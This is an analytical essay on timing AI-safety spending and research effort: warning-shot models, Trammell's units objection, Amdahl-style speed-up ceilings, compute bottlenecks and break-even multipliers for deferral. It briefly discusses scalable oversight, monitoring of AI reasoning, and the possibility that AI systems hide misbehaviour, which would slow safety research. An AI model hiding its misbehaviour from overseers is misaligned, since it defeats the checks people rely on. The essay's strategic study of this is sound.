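Both warnings involve spending at the same annual rate, 10 percent in half a year or 20 percent in a year, so the longer one only lets the same effort run for twice as long. The first six months raised utility by 36 percent and the second six months by a further 15 percent. The runs don't show what would happen if a funder could release more money within a fixed six months, which someone deciding how much to hold back needs to know.

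### Why the warning raised early spending

In Cook and Corlouer's runs, the best plan for a funder who knew that a warning would come was to spend faster from the start rather than save more for the warning. They called this perhaps unexpected. They suspected that the warning works like a larger initial budget. In their model, a richer funder spends a larger share of its money each year because it can reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

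Last-minute work can make early work more valuable. If the chance of success, Q, follows an S-shaped curve, the gain from one more unit of preparedness is proportional to Q(1 − Q). At a 10 percent chance of success, that product is 0.09. If last-minute work will raise the chance to 20 percent anyway, the product is 0.16, so each unit of early work is worth 78 percent more. The effect reverses once the chance of success is well above half, because the curve flattens again.

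The late exponents also favor spending early over saving. Last-minute research hardly depends on how much money is left, so the funder gets most of the benefit of the warning without saving for it. Only a tenth of each dollar saved can be spent before AI arrives. With α′ at 0.3, doubling the stock of research before the warning raises output during the warning period by 23 percent, more than ten times the gain from doubling the remaining money.

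Cook later remarked, in a forum discussion of the model, that if there are many good opportunities to spend after a warning, the rates calculated without one are probably too high. In the runs, adding a warning pushed the rates up, but this is compatible with Cook's remark because the effect of a warning depends on how much a larger reserve adds to late research. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold reserve adds only 12 percent, so there is little reason to build one. If the exponent stays at 0.3, a tenfold reserve doubles late research, and saving can be better if most of the money is also spendable and each dollar goes further than before. The runs therefore apply to a warning after which extra money adds very little, whereas people who expect a productive crunch period expect late money to remain useful.

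### Trammell's objection and the repair

The economist Philip Trammell found a fault in how the warning stage represents productivity. Cook and Corlouer made late spending more or less productive by changing the exponent, but the effect of that change depends on the unit of money the model uses.

Suppose a funder spends $500 million a year and research becomes more productive, so the exponent on spending rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, output rises from 500^0.3 = 6.45 to 500^0.6 = 41.6, a 6.45-fold increase. If it is measured in billions, output falls from 0.5^0.3 = 0.81 to 0.5^0.6 = 0.66, a drop of 19 percent. The results differ because a higher exponent increases output only when the spending figure is above one and reduces it when the figure is below one, which here depends on the choice of unit.

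With Cook's own parameters, too, the effect of lowering the exponent depends on the unit used for money. Spending 10 percent of $4 billion over six months, with half going to research, gives a research rate of $400 million a year. Leaving aside the effect of the existing stock, lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts output to 22 percent of its normal level if money is counted in millions, as Cook and Corlouer did. In thousands, it cuts output to 4 percent. In billions, it raises output by 26 percent, even though the lower exponent is a guess meant to represent a bad time for research.

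Cook replied that the fault can't affect the main results, because they assume no spending after a warning, and that lowering the exponent at least has an effect in the intended direction when money is measured in millions. Both points are correct, but the 36 and 56 percent figures depend on late spending, and the unit of money affects their size.

He proposed to keep the same exponent in both stages and to multiply late output by a constant, so that spending at rate x yields x^η before the warning and k·x^η after it. If k is 2 and η is 0.3, the $500 million yields 6.45 before and 12.9 after in millions, and 0.81 before and 1.62 after in billions. The ratio is 2 both times. In general, measuring money in a unit c times as large divides both outputs by c^η, and the common factor cancels:

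k·(x/c)^η / (x/c)^η = k

The model then measures knowledge on a different scale, and the modeller can convert the S-shaped curve and the starting stock to that scale. This k is the late multiplier of the basic model, which represents crowding separately with η. Changing the exponent mixes the effect of the multiplier with that of crowding.

Cook's proposal covers returns to spending, but in the original parameters the exponent on existing research also changes at the warning, from 0 to 0.3, so the choice of units matters there too. Counting money in billions instead of millions shrinks the measured stock of research to about an eighth. Because an eighth to the power 0.3 is 0.54, the same k would then produce research only about half as fast after the warning. Using the same exponent in both stages removes this dependence on units, and so does measuring the stock relative to some fixed level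 before raising it to a power.

Cook later wrote that the implementation of the warning was "subtly problematic" and that he had not computed the results with a corrected approach. No recalculated version has followed. The closest substitute is an extension from November 2022, in which he drew nearly all the parameters at random and gave late spending the same returns as early spending, which amounts to a k of 1. The best constant rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year. With one change of rate allowed, it was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. Cook noted that these rates would probably be higher without the late spending, which is consistent with his other remark. They are well below the 12 percent in the middle of the table, but the two exercises differ in too many other ways for the warning to explain the whole gap, and he based the new rates on few samples.

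Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder, because someone who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, which makes the problem a game. Cook thought one big funder was a good enough description of a community with a shared goal. That description fitted 2022 better than it fits a field waiting for the founders and staff of AI companies to sell their shares. Cook and Corlouer's equations leave out outside money and research, so the crowding that Kaufman and Manifund worry about cannot occur in the model. Cook and Corlouer said the missing outside research was probably the model's biggest weakness.

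### Missed, false and late warnings

In the model, a warning always comes, is always correct, and leaves exactly as much time as expected. A real warning can fail to come, be false, or leave more or less time than expected, and each of these failures harms a planner in a different way.

If the warning never comes, the reserve will still be unspent when AI arrives. To the extent that the late multiplier comes from urgency, a missed warning also leaves everyone else working at their ordinary pace. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, an essay on charities that work at different speeds, suggests shifting further towards fast-acting projects as the probability of arrival rises, without waiting for certainty. A safety funder can spend a reserve in the same way. At a 10 percent chance of arrival within the year, a dollar kept for another year has to become 1.11 times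 as useful to be worth keeping, and at 50 percent it has to become twice as useful. A funder who follows this rule will have spent much of the reserve before anyone can be sure, and so depends less on a clear warning.

A false alarm makes the planner rush, and with η = 0.3, spending a reserve in a tenth of the planned time produces only a fifth as much research. Research that doesn't go out of date is still useful, but the money is gone when the real warning comes. A funder who is ready to spend everything at the first alarm accepts that risk to get the most from a true one. Cook and Corlouer don't model false alarms, but their 10 percent limit would reduce the damage, since a funder who responded to three of them would still have 73 percent of the money.

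Late warnings may be the most common problem, because a warning is useful only for the time left after people have acted on it. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay that urges donors to give early, good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. A fixed sum spent evenly over T years yields research in proportion to T^(1−η). With η at 0.3 and a six-month warning, a three-month decision therefore loses 38 percent of the late research, a five-month decision loses 71 percent, and a six-month decision loses all of it. Turning shares into cash can also be slow. According to the essay, Anthropic employees will have to wait months to sell their shares even after the company sells shares to the public.

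Funders can remove some of this delay in advance by agreeing with researchers what they will do when a warning comes, and by building organisations that can take in a lot of money quickly. MacAskill, as quoted by Manifund, says that spending now in order to give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time will often look best of all. Manifund thinks such spending is hard to tell apart from ordinary giving, because today's grants get new organisations started and show funders what works. Both take calendar time, so a funder who has given away very little before the warning will still be learning how to give during the six months that were supposed to matter most.

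## AI assistants in the production of safety research

Better information and urgency could raise the late multiplier in any field with a deadline. AI help is specific to AI safety, because the technology that sets the deadline may also do much of the research. The basic model has only one input, effort, so a modeller has to decide which part of the work AI help makes more productive. People who agree on how good the assistants will be can make this decision differently, and so disagree about whether anyone should work on safety now.

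### A single factor

The simplest approach is to multiply late output by a constant factor, k, as Cook does. The modeller chooses a speed-up and calculates the late multiplier from it. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate of this kind by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He imagines, "quite optimistically", one year in which AI triples the speed of work and another in which it raises it tenfold. Those two years would contain 13 years' worth of work, 11 more than usual. He halves the gain to account for integration delays, safety costs and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular, which leaves about six extra years. The two years would then contain about eight years' worth of work, so k averages about 4.

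A tenfold productivity gain from AI can mean two things. If AI lets a team finish in one year what would have taken it ten, k is 10. If AI instead gives the team the equivalent of ten times as many people, all working at once, diminishing returns apply, and with η = 0.3, k is about 2. When staff say that AI has made them four times as productive, they could mean either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected several such reports and found the magnitudes hard to interpret.

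A single speed-up factor also leaves out how much the speed-up depends on the kind of work. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher describes switching an agenda from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to read. The researcher now expects that another 6 to 12 months of better tools will make the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a year earlier, a smaller speed-up than before the switch.

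### Tasks that stay slow

A task model separates the work that AI can speed up from the work it can't. Let f be the share of working time that goes to the first kind, and let s be how many times faster AI makes it. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − f years for the unchanged tasks and f/s years for the rest, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. With f = 0.8 and s = 20, the project takes 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 years, a speed-up of about 4.2. Even if the automated tasks took no time, the project would take 0.2 years, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

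| Share of work sped up, f | s = 5 | s = 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

Making the assistants faster soon helps very little. If they can do 80 percent of the work (f = 0.8), doubling s from 20 to 40 raises the overall speed-up from 4.2 to 4.5. Keeping s at 20 and extending the assistants to 90 percent of the work raises it from 4.2 to 6.9.

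Nobody knows f, the share of the work that must stay human. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that every published estimate of it comes from studies of how people spend their time now. None measures the minimum human share the work requires. Current time use could overstate f, because a researcher may spend a third of the week reading results that an AI system could read. It could also understate f, because it doesn't include the hours that people will later spend checking what AI has done.

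The share also changes as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how fast it changes for AI research in general. The estimate uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. If AI can do every task below some length, and long tasks are as rare as they are in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. A ceiling of 5 would become about 12 after one doubling and 31 after two. At the low end of the paper's range, each doubling automates only 30 percent of what is left, and the first raises the ceiling from 5 to 7. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months, so a planner who puts today's f into a model of the crunch period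 will set k too low.

For safety research, f depends on whether people can split the work into short tasks. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* notes that an agenda that splits into tasks of a couple of hours will speed up much sooner than one whose smallest useful tasks take days or weeks. Early work on breaking problems down can therefore make late work faster. If it raised f from 0.8 to 0.9 while s stayed at 20, each hour of late research would yield 66 percent more.

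Forecasters can also define a milestone in a way that rules out a bottleneck. A comment in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* defends the milestones in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, by reading each one as a claim about the weakest capability involved. A "superhuman coder" must beat every research engineer at every engineering task, so no slow engineering task remains. That makes the speedup s very large, but the accelerated fraction f is still only engineering's share of the research.

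### Human and AI labour as imperfect substitutes

Researchers can change the mix of tasks in a project, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the proportions are fixed. If experiments become almost free, for example, researchers may run a hundred instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is the percentage by which a cost-conscious user increases the ratio of one input to another when the first becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the second. When ε is 0, the proportions never change. When ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of either limits output however much of the other a team has. When ε is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

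Tadepalli's model applies this to research tasks. People can do all of them and AI can do a share f. If AI labour were unlimited, output could rise to at most

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−ε))

times what the people could produce alone. At ε = 0 this is 1/(1 − f), the ceiling in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling for f = 0.8 is 62 instead of 5. His formula also gives the output for a limited supply of AI labour, here measured in researcher-equivalents per human researcher.

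| AI labour per human | Output at ε = 0 | Output at ε = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 200 | 5 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 62 |

Computing power is the limit in the top row, where three AI workers and one person can do at most four people's work even if AI can do every task. Tadepalli similarly argues that, in AI research as a whole, automating more tasks without more computing power, or more efficient use of it, only spreads the same AI workers over more tasks. A safety team with excellent assistants but few chips to run them on therefore has a low multiplier.

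The value 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, and Tadepalli allows anything from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling for f = 0.8 would be about 13,000. The formula shows what a forecast depends on, but it is not a reliable way to estimate a late multiplier.

### Compute for experiments

AI workers also need computing power for their experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out. If experiments and thinking are complements, a fixed supply of chips will eventually stop extra AI labour from speeding up research.

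Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate ε for these two inputs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how far each company shifted from staff towards compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make the two easy to substitute. They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, since researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow. This gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

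The data aren't enough to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses such estimates to calculate the greatest possible speed-up with compute fixed and labour unlimited. The usual economic estimates give a ceiling of between 2 and about 100, and 0.7, a value often cited for US manufacturing, gives about 6. Forethought thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible for AI research and one below 30 doubtful. The usual estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they measure the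 effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms would also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. These are good reasons to distrust a low ceiling, but the figure of 30 rests on Forethought's own judgement and conversations with AI researchers.

All these ceilings assume that labour and compute start out equally important. If compute instead starts at a share c of research costs, the ceiling is c^(−ε/(1−ε)). With ε at two thirds, this is 4 when c is a half, 16 when c is a quarter and 100 when c is a tenth. For safety research, the starting share may be low. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10, where 10 means that compute hardly limits progress. The safety areas average 8.1 and the capability areas 4.5, and alignment theory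 scores 10. The scores combine the author's judgement with ratings by AI systems.

By that reasoning, AI labour could raise the output of theoretical safety work much more than that of work that involves training large models. Some safety methods may need large experiments too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes algorithmic improvements that help mainly at large scale, so compute limits the search for more of them. Compute would also limit work on a safety method whose flaws show only in large models.

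Good judgement can save compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. The system under test designed each experiment, and a separate coding agent ran it on a single chip, with each attempt limited to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts tried each of the eight tasks under the same conditions. By the paper's measure, the best model got 2.3 times as much out of each hour of compute as the best expert on each task, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This is direct evidence that AI labour can replace some compute, though the tasks give quick feedback and success is easy to verify.

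Other agents have used compute less well. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects on much more powerful chips, and the average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to poor experimental design. *ComputeWise* (2026) selected tasks on which agents kept wasting chip time. Agents working on them without help took a median of 1.44 times as long as an efficient schedule to reach a supported answer.

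In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on less reliable data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers of safety teams said that doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, a planner should save for both researchers and compute or expect a small multiplier.

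### Adding or multiplying

The models so far show how much research a team can produce with AI, but not what today's human work will be worth then. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* gives two simple answers. Let E be the human research or understanding that people have built up before the crunch period, and A the AI labour available during it. In the additive model, there is a certain amount of research to do and it doesn't matter who does it:

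R = E + A

In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI researchers, and the better they understand the subject, the more they get out of them:

R = E · A

One more unit of early work adds one unit of research in the additive model and A units in the multiplicative one. In the essay's example, every point of research experience gained today is worth ten times as much at crunch time.

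The effect on the chance of success depends on how success responds to research. If it rises with the logarithm of R, as in Cotton-Barratt's rule, the value of an extra unit of early work is proportional to 1/(E + A) in the additive model and to 1/E in the multiplicative one. Suppose E is 100 and A is 10,000. One more unit of early work raises total research by 0.01 percent if the two add and by 1 percent if they multiply. As AI labour grows, the value of early work falls in the additive model. In the multiplicative model, early work produces more research, but each unit of research adds proportionally less to the chance of success, so the value of early work stays proportional to 1/E. If success instead follows an S-shaped curve, the value of early work in this model grows with AI labour on the steep part of the curve.

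The truth may lie between the two models, and varying the elasticity of substitution between human understanding and AI labour covers that range. Suppose the two inputs contribute equally at first, and AI labour then grows 100-fold. The table shows how much a 10 percent increase in understanding would then raise output.

| Elasticity between understanding and AI labour | Gain from 10% more understanding |
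|---|---|
| Infinite (additive) | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 1 (multiplicative, equal weights) | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between early understanding and AI labour is 2, early understanding is nine times as valuable as in the additive model, but still much less valuable than when the two multiply. If the elasticity is below one, extra AI labour achieves little without understanding.

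In the additive model, human and AI output simply add, so an hour of human research yields no more in the crunch period than it does now, and the late multiplier for human labour is 1. People who think present work is marginal usually have something like this model in mind. An hour of human research is small next to the AI output whether it is done now or later, but the early hour is available even if AI arrives ahead of schedule. The additive model can therefore be a reason to save money for computing power, or to do something other than research, but it gives researchers no reason to save their own effort.

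In the multiplicative model, the right time to learn depends on how much AI labour the learning can still guide. Someone who understands the subject when the crunch period begins can apply that understanding to all of the AI labour, while someone who learns steadily during it applies each new piece, on average, to only half. The late multiplier for learning is therefore 0.5 if people learn no faster than now and nothing they know goes out of date. It rises to 2 if only a quarter of what they learned earlier still applies, and further if AI tutors speed up learning. This favours early study of whatever will stay relevant. The essay itself recommends ambitious ideas and methods that the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

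### Subject expertise or oversight

A reply to the essay accepts that people may become supervisors, but disputes how they should prepare. Someone who wants AI systems to solve problem X early in the crunch period could study X now, so that they can guide the systems as they would a graduate student. Or they could work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking and controlling AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge, such as monitoring their reasoning or formally verifying their output. The reply favours oversight, arguing that a lack of good supervisors would hold research back only briefly compared with a lack of safe ways to deploy the most powerful models. It adds that better oversight would also help people working on problems other than X.

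A third factor, v, the fraction of the available AI labour that people can safely use, puts this into the model:

R = E · v · A

If oversight work raises v from 20 to 25 percent, research output rises by a quarter in every field, whereas expertise that gets a quarter more out of the assistants helps only in its own field. The advantage of oversight shrinks as v approaches 100 percent, its maximum. A planner who expects companies to use their best models for safety research whether or not doing so is safe should attribute less of the extra output to oversight, though oversight would still reduce the danger.

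The essay's author objected that nobody can say when two plans carry "the same chance of catastrophe". Experts' estimates of the overall danger range from 99 percent to 0.0001 percent, and the author thinks only basic scientific progress of the kind the reply ranks second could narrow that range. The defender of oversight answered that the relevant risk is the much narrower one that a particular model, already tested and used in a particular way, causes a particular catastrophe, and that in practice it would be enough for a company's safety team to worry equally about two plans. The author didn't accept that anyone can quantify these narrower risks either. Neither side showed how much research a given amount of expertise or oversight would produce. But the author mainly objects to the claim that the risk stays constant, and oversight can still make more AI labour usable if a company relies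 on its safety team's judgement.

In 2025, another commenter found language models useful only on questions the commenter could almost answer unaided, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one. The later *TasteVal* results weaken the case for human expertise where a test score shows which answer is better. They provide much less evidence about conceptual work, where somebody still has to recognise a good answer.

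*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation could make supervision easier or harder. AI systems leave detailed logs and can help check the work, and people who no longer write code have more time to review it. But automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, and people who stop doing the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If so, the crunch period is a poor time to acquire that knowledge.

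In the reply, the advocate of oversight also lists as early tasks problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as very conceptual research and policy, and problems that a few years of effort could make easy to hand over. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* adds the infrastructure and experience that teams need to use automated researchers in real projects. All of this makes later AI labour more productive, so the value of this early work depends on that labour arriving.

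### Who receives the multiplier

A multiplier on AI labour first benefits whoever can pay for computing power. In the additive model, a dollar saved for the crunch period may buy many times more research than a dollar spent today, while an hour of human work produces no more than before. In the multiplicative model, people who can direct AI researchers also become far more productive. But researchers cannot save working hours as funders save money, and the closest they can come is to spend time now training for that role. A planner therefore needs at least two multipliers for the crunch period, one for money and one for people.

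The same assistants also speed up capability research, the work of making AI more powerful, which can shorten the crunch period. Suppose the period covers a fixed amount of capability progress, and AI makes capability research c times faster and safety research g times faster. The period then lasts 1/c as long, and a safety team working throughout it produces g/c times as much as it would have without AI, so a tenfold speedup in both leaves the team's total output unchanged.

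A planner who has saved a fixed budget does somewhat better, because the budget can still be spent in the shorter time, at diminishing returns. Its output changes by a factor of

g · c^(−(1−η))

With η = 0.3 and both kinds of research ten times faster, the saved budget produces twice as much as it would have over the longer period. If safety research becomes only five times faster, the gain disappears. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. If three years were compressed into one, safety research would have to become 2.2 times faster to make up for the lost time.

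*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most capability research will reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. It rates each area on seven factors and combines them into a score for how easily AI could speed it up. Capability areas average 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. Safety research's low need for compute raises its score, but its feedback quality is rated 3.4 on average, against 7.5 for capability research. The result depends on the weights given to the factors, which the author is unsure about. The two groups would tie if compute had slightly more than twice its assigned weight. Chan and colleagues also think safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour.

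Companies can change the balance by deciding who can use their AI systems. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the bad case, in which huge numbers of fast AI researchers improve capabilities while safety depends on slow humans. Companies say they will redirect AI labour towards safety when the time comes, but none has committed to a specific share, according to the introduction to Wiblin's 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The forecast of slower safety research proposes that a company could use each new model only for safety work for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If that model made safety research ten times faster, the month would yield ten months' worth of work before the model shortened the crunch period.

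## How large the late multiplier must be

To justify deferral, the late multiplier must exceed one by enough to make up for both the chance that AI arrives while the planner is still waiting and the output a field loses by squeezing its effort into a few months. Simple models can quantify each loss, but their inputs are illustrative, and changing a single assumption can move the break-even multiplier from below 2 to above 20.

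### Constant returns

Suppose that output is proportional to effort (η = 1) and that productivity depends on the calendar date. A unit of effort spent today adds one unit of safety knowledge. A unit saved for Δ years adds k units if AI has not arrived by then, and nothing if it has. With a constant hazard h, the chance of no arrival is e^(−hΔ), so saving pays when

k · e^(−hΔ) > 1

and the break-even multiplier is e^(hΔ). At a hazard of 20 percent a year, the chance that AI has not arrived after three years is 55 percent, so k must exceed 1.8. At 10 percent a year the chance is 74 percent and k must exceed 1.35.

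| Wait | h = 5% | h = 10% | h = 20% | h = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 years | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |

Long waits are harder to justify because the hazard compounds. If productivity triples over three years, waiting is worthwhile at a hazard of 10 or 20 percent. If the tripling takes ten years, waiting is barely worthwhile at 10 percent and much worse than working now at 20 percent.

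Now add the return on savings, r, and the discount rate, d. If productivity grows steadily at a rate g, then k = e^(gΔ), and the condition for waiting becomes

g + r > h + d

For waiting to be worthwhile, productivity growth (g) plus the return on savings (r) must exceed the arrival hazard plus the discount rate. g should include any obsolescence of early work, because the multiplier k already accounts for retention. If knowledge loses 3 percent of its value a year, g is three percentage points higher than the growth in research speed alone. For researchers, r is zero because they cannot save working hours.

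The growth rule works when progress is steady or slowing down, but it is easy to misuse when a jump lies ahead. Suppose tools stay the same for two years and then triple productivity in the third. Today g is zero, below a hazard of 20 percent, so under the rule the planner should spend now. But waiting three years would triple productivity, well above the factor of 1.8 needed to justify the wait. In such cases the planner has to compare the total productivity gain with the gain needed to offset the hazard over the whole wait.

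The assumption of constant returns matters most here because it makes the answer all or nothing. Cook and Corlouer started with a 20 percent return on savings and a 2 percent discount rate. At those rates, with η = 1, a funder should save everything whenever the hazard is below 18 percent, even if productivity never rises. The return in their model later falls to 8.5 percent, based on the long-run record of the US stock market, which lowers the critical hazard to 6.5 percent. In their actual schedules the funder spends steadily from the start, largely because η is 0.3, and at that value saving everything for one burst would waste most of the money.

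The table also counts a unit of knowledge as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, but on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule it is worth more if AI comes early. Let A be the total work done if AI arrives during the wait, and B the total if it arrives afterwards. A unit spent today helps in both cases and a saved unit helps only in the later one, so the break-even multiplier becomes

k = 1 + (chance of arrival during the wait / chance of arrival after it) × (B/A)

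When A and B are equal, this gives the numbers in the table. If the field will have done three times as much work by the later date, the break-even multiplier for a three-year wait rises from 1.8 to 3.5 at a hazard of 20 percent, and from 1.35 to 2.0 at 10 percent. The case for working now is therefore stronger in a fast-growing field than the hazard alone implies.

### Waiting for faster computers

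Scientists with long calculations to run have faced a similar choice. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), a light-hearted paper that by its own footnote took two days to write, worked out when an astronomer should go to the beach and buy a faster computer later. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today, then waiting s months before buying one means finishing after

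s + N · 2^(−s/18) months

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best wait:

s = 26 · ln(N/26)

The 26-month threshold is 18/ln 2, the number of months in which computing power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A calculation that would take less than 26 months should start immediately. One that would take 41.2 months now should start after a year, when it will take 26 months and finish 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately.

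Waiting a month delays the rest of the job by a month and shortens it by the growth rate, g, times its remaining length. Waiting therefore brings the finish date forward only while the job would take longer than 1/g. Adding an arrival hazard does not change this rule for a project that is useful only when finished, because the plan that finishes soonest is also the most likely to finish before AI arrives. The hazard mattered under constant returns because a planner could turn effort into knowledge immediately.

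The case for waiting depends on growth continuing as expected. *Simulations* (2012), which restates the rule for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A planner who waits for better AI tools is also relying on an extrapolation, though recent progress shows little sign of slowing.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to companies that train AI models for a fixed deadline. A company that starts later gets better hardware but has less time to use it, and the best length for a training run is again 1/g. With hardware improving at 28 percent a year, that is about 3.6 years. Adding the paper's estimate of 54 percent a year for better algorithms cuts it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the calculation with algorithms improving threefold a year, which lowered the median to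 8.6 months.

Suppose AI tools double a safety research team's speed every six months. Then 1/g is 8.7 months, and any project that would take less time than that should start now. Even this overstates the case for waiting, because Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that the scientist keeps the same computer for the whole job, whereas a research team can adopt a better assistant halfway through a project. If switching takes no time, a team that starts today can never finish later than one that waits. The Gottbrath model fits money better than labour, since a funder who has bought computing time cannot exchange it for the faster chips of two years later.

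Researchers can gain by postponing a project if they have other work to do in the meantime. *Automating AI safety*, a guide to projects that help AI agents do safety experiments, suggests that it is often better to complete ten small projects in six months and a big one in the next two than to spend seven months on the big one. In this example, postponing the big project delays its completion by one month.

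The advice assumes that the big project becomes 3.5 times as fast within six months. It also depends on how much the small projects would speed up, which the example doesn't specify. A team that did the big project first would need seven months for it and then 6/m months for the small ones, where m is their speed-up by then. If the small projects did not speed up at all, the team would finish everything after 13 months, compared with eight if it did them first. If they also became 3.5 times as fast, it would finish after 8.7 months, and the order would hardly matter. If they became more than six times as fast, the team would finish sooner by doing the big project first.

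### Diminishing returns and a short crunch period

The case for leaving effort to the end is strongest when work can be split among any number of workers. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a company renting its chips should wait as long as possible, then train briefly on far more of them just before the deadline. Safety research is harder to divide, so the returns exponent in the model must be below one.

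Suppose a planner has a budget M to divide between n ordinary years and a crunch period of T years. The planner spends at a steady rate x₀ in the ordinary years and x₁ in the crunch period. Let p be the chance that the crunch period is usable, which requires a warning in time, resources that can move quickly, and AI systems safe enough to work with. The expected stock of knowledge is

n · x₀^η + p · k · T · x₁^η

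where total spending, n·x₀ + T·x₁, equals M. At the best split, the last unit spent in each period adds the same amount:

η · x₀^(η−1) = p · k · η · x₁^(η−1)

Solving for the ratio of the two rates gives

x₁/x₀ = (pk)^(1/(1−η))

Multiplying each rate by the length of its period then gives the ratio of total effort:

late effort / early effort = (T/n) · (pk)^(1/(1−η))

With five ordinary years, a six-month crunch period and η = 0.3, the planner should spend at the same rate throughout if pk is 1. The crunch period then gets 9 percent of the budget because it makes up 9 percent of the time. Holding back half the budget means spending ten times as fast during the crunch period, and is best only when pk is about 5. Holding back 90 percent is best only when pk is about 23. The table compares the best split with the two extremes, scaled so that spending everything in the ordinary years scores 1.

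| pk | Best share to hold back | Knowledge from the best split | Knowledge from holding back everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.07 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 21% | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 73% | 2.49 | 2.00 |
| 23 | 90% | 4.95 | 4.59 |

The break-even multiplier rises with the amount already held back. These thresholds apply to pk, the chance p that the crunch period will be usable times the multiplier k, so if p is one half, k must be 10 to justify holding back half. A planner who cares more about the chance of success than about average knowledge should hold back even less when p is well below one, because an unusable crunch period leaves only the early work.

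Full deferral is never best in this model, however large k is. The yield of one more early unit is proportional to x₀^(η−1), which rises without limit as early spending falls towards zero, so the first early units always add more than the last late ones. For the same reason, the planner should always save something for the late period if p is above zero. Both results come from the shape of the power function near zero, which nobody has measured for safety research.

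The argument applies to the field as a whole. A small donor takes everyone else's spending as given, so saving everything can be right for that donor if pk is high enough to outweigh the crowding in the crunch period.

A shorter crunch period means more crowding for the same total effort. With η = 0.3, the pk at which holding back half is best is (n/T)^0.7. This threshold is 1.9 for a crunch period of two years, 5 for six months and about 18 for one month. Cook's 90 percent interval for the length of a warning is one month to two years, so uncertainty about the length alone moves the threshold ninefold.

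The formula also treats n as known. Suppose a planner sets aside half the budget and spreads the rest over five years, but the crunch period begins after two. By then the planner has spent only 20 percent of the budget. The other 80 percent contributes nothing unless a warning comes, in which case it can still fund late research, but at a lower rate of return than planned.

**The returns exponent.** Higher values of η make it less costly to concentrate effort, so a smaller multiplier is enough.

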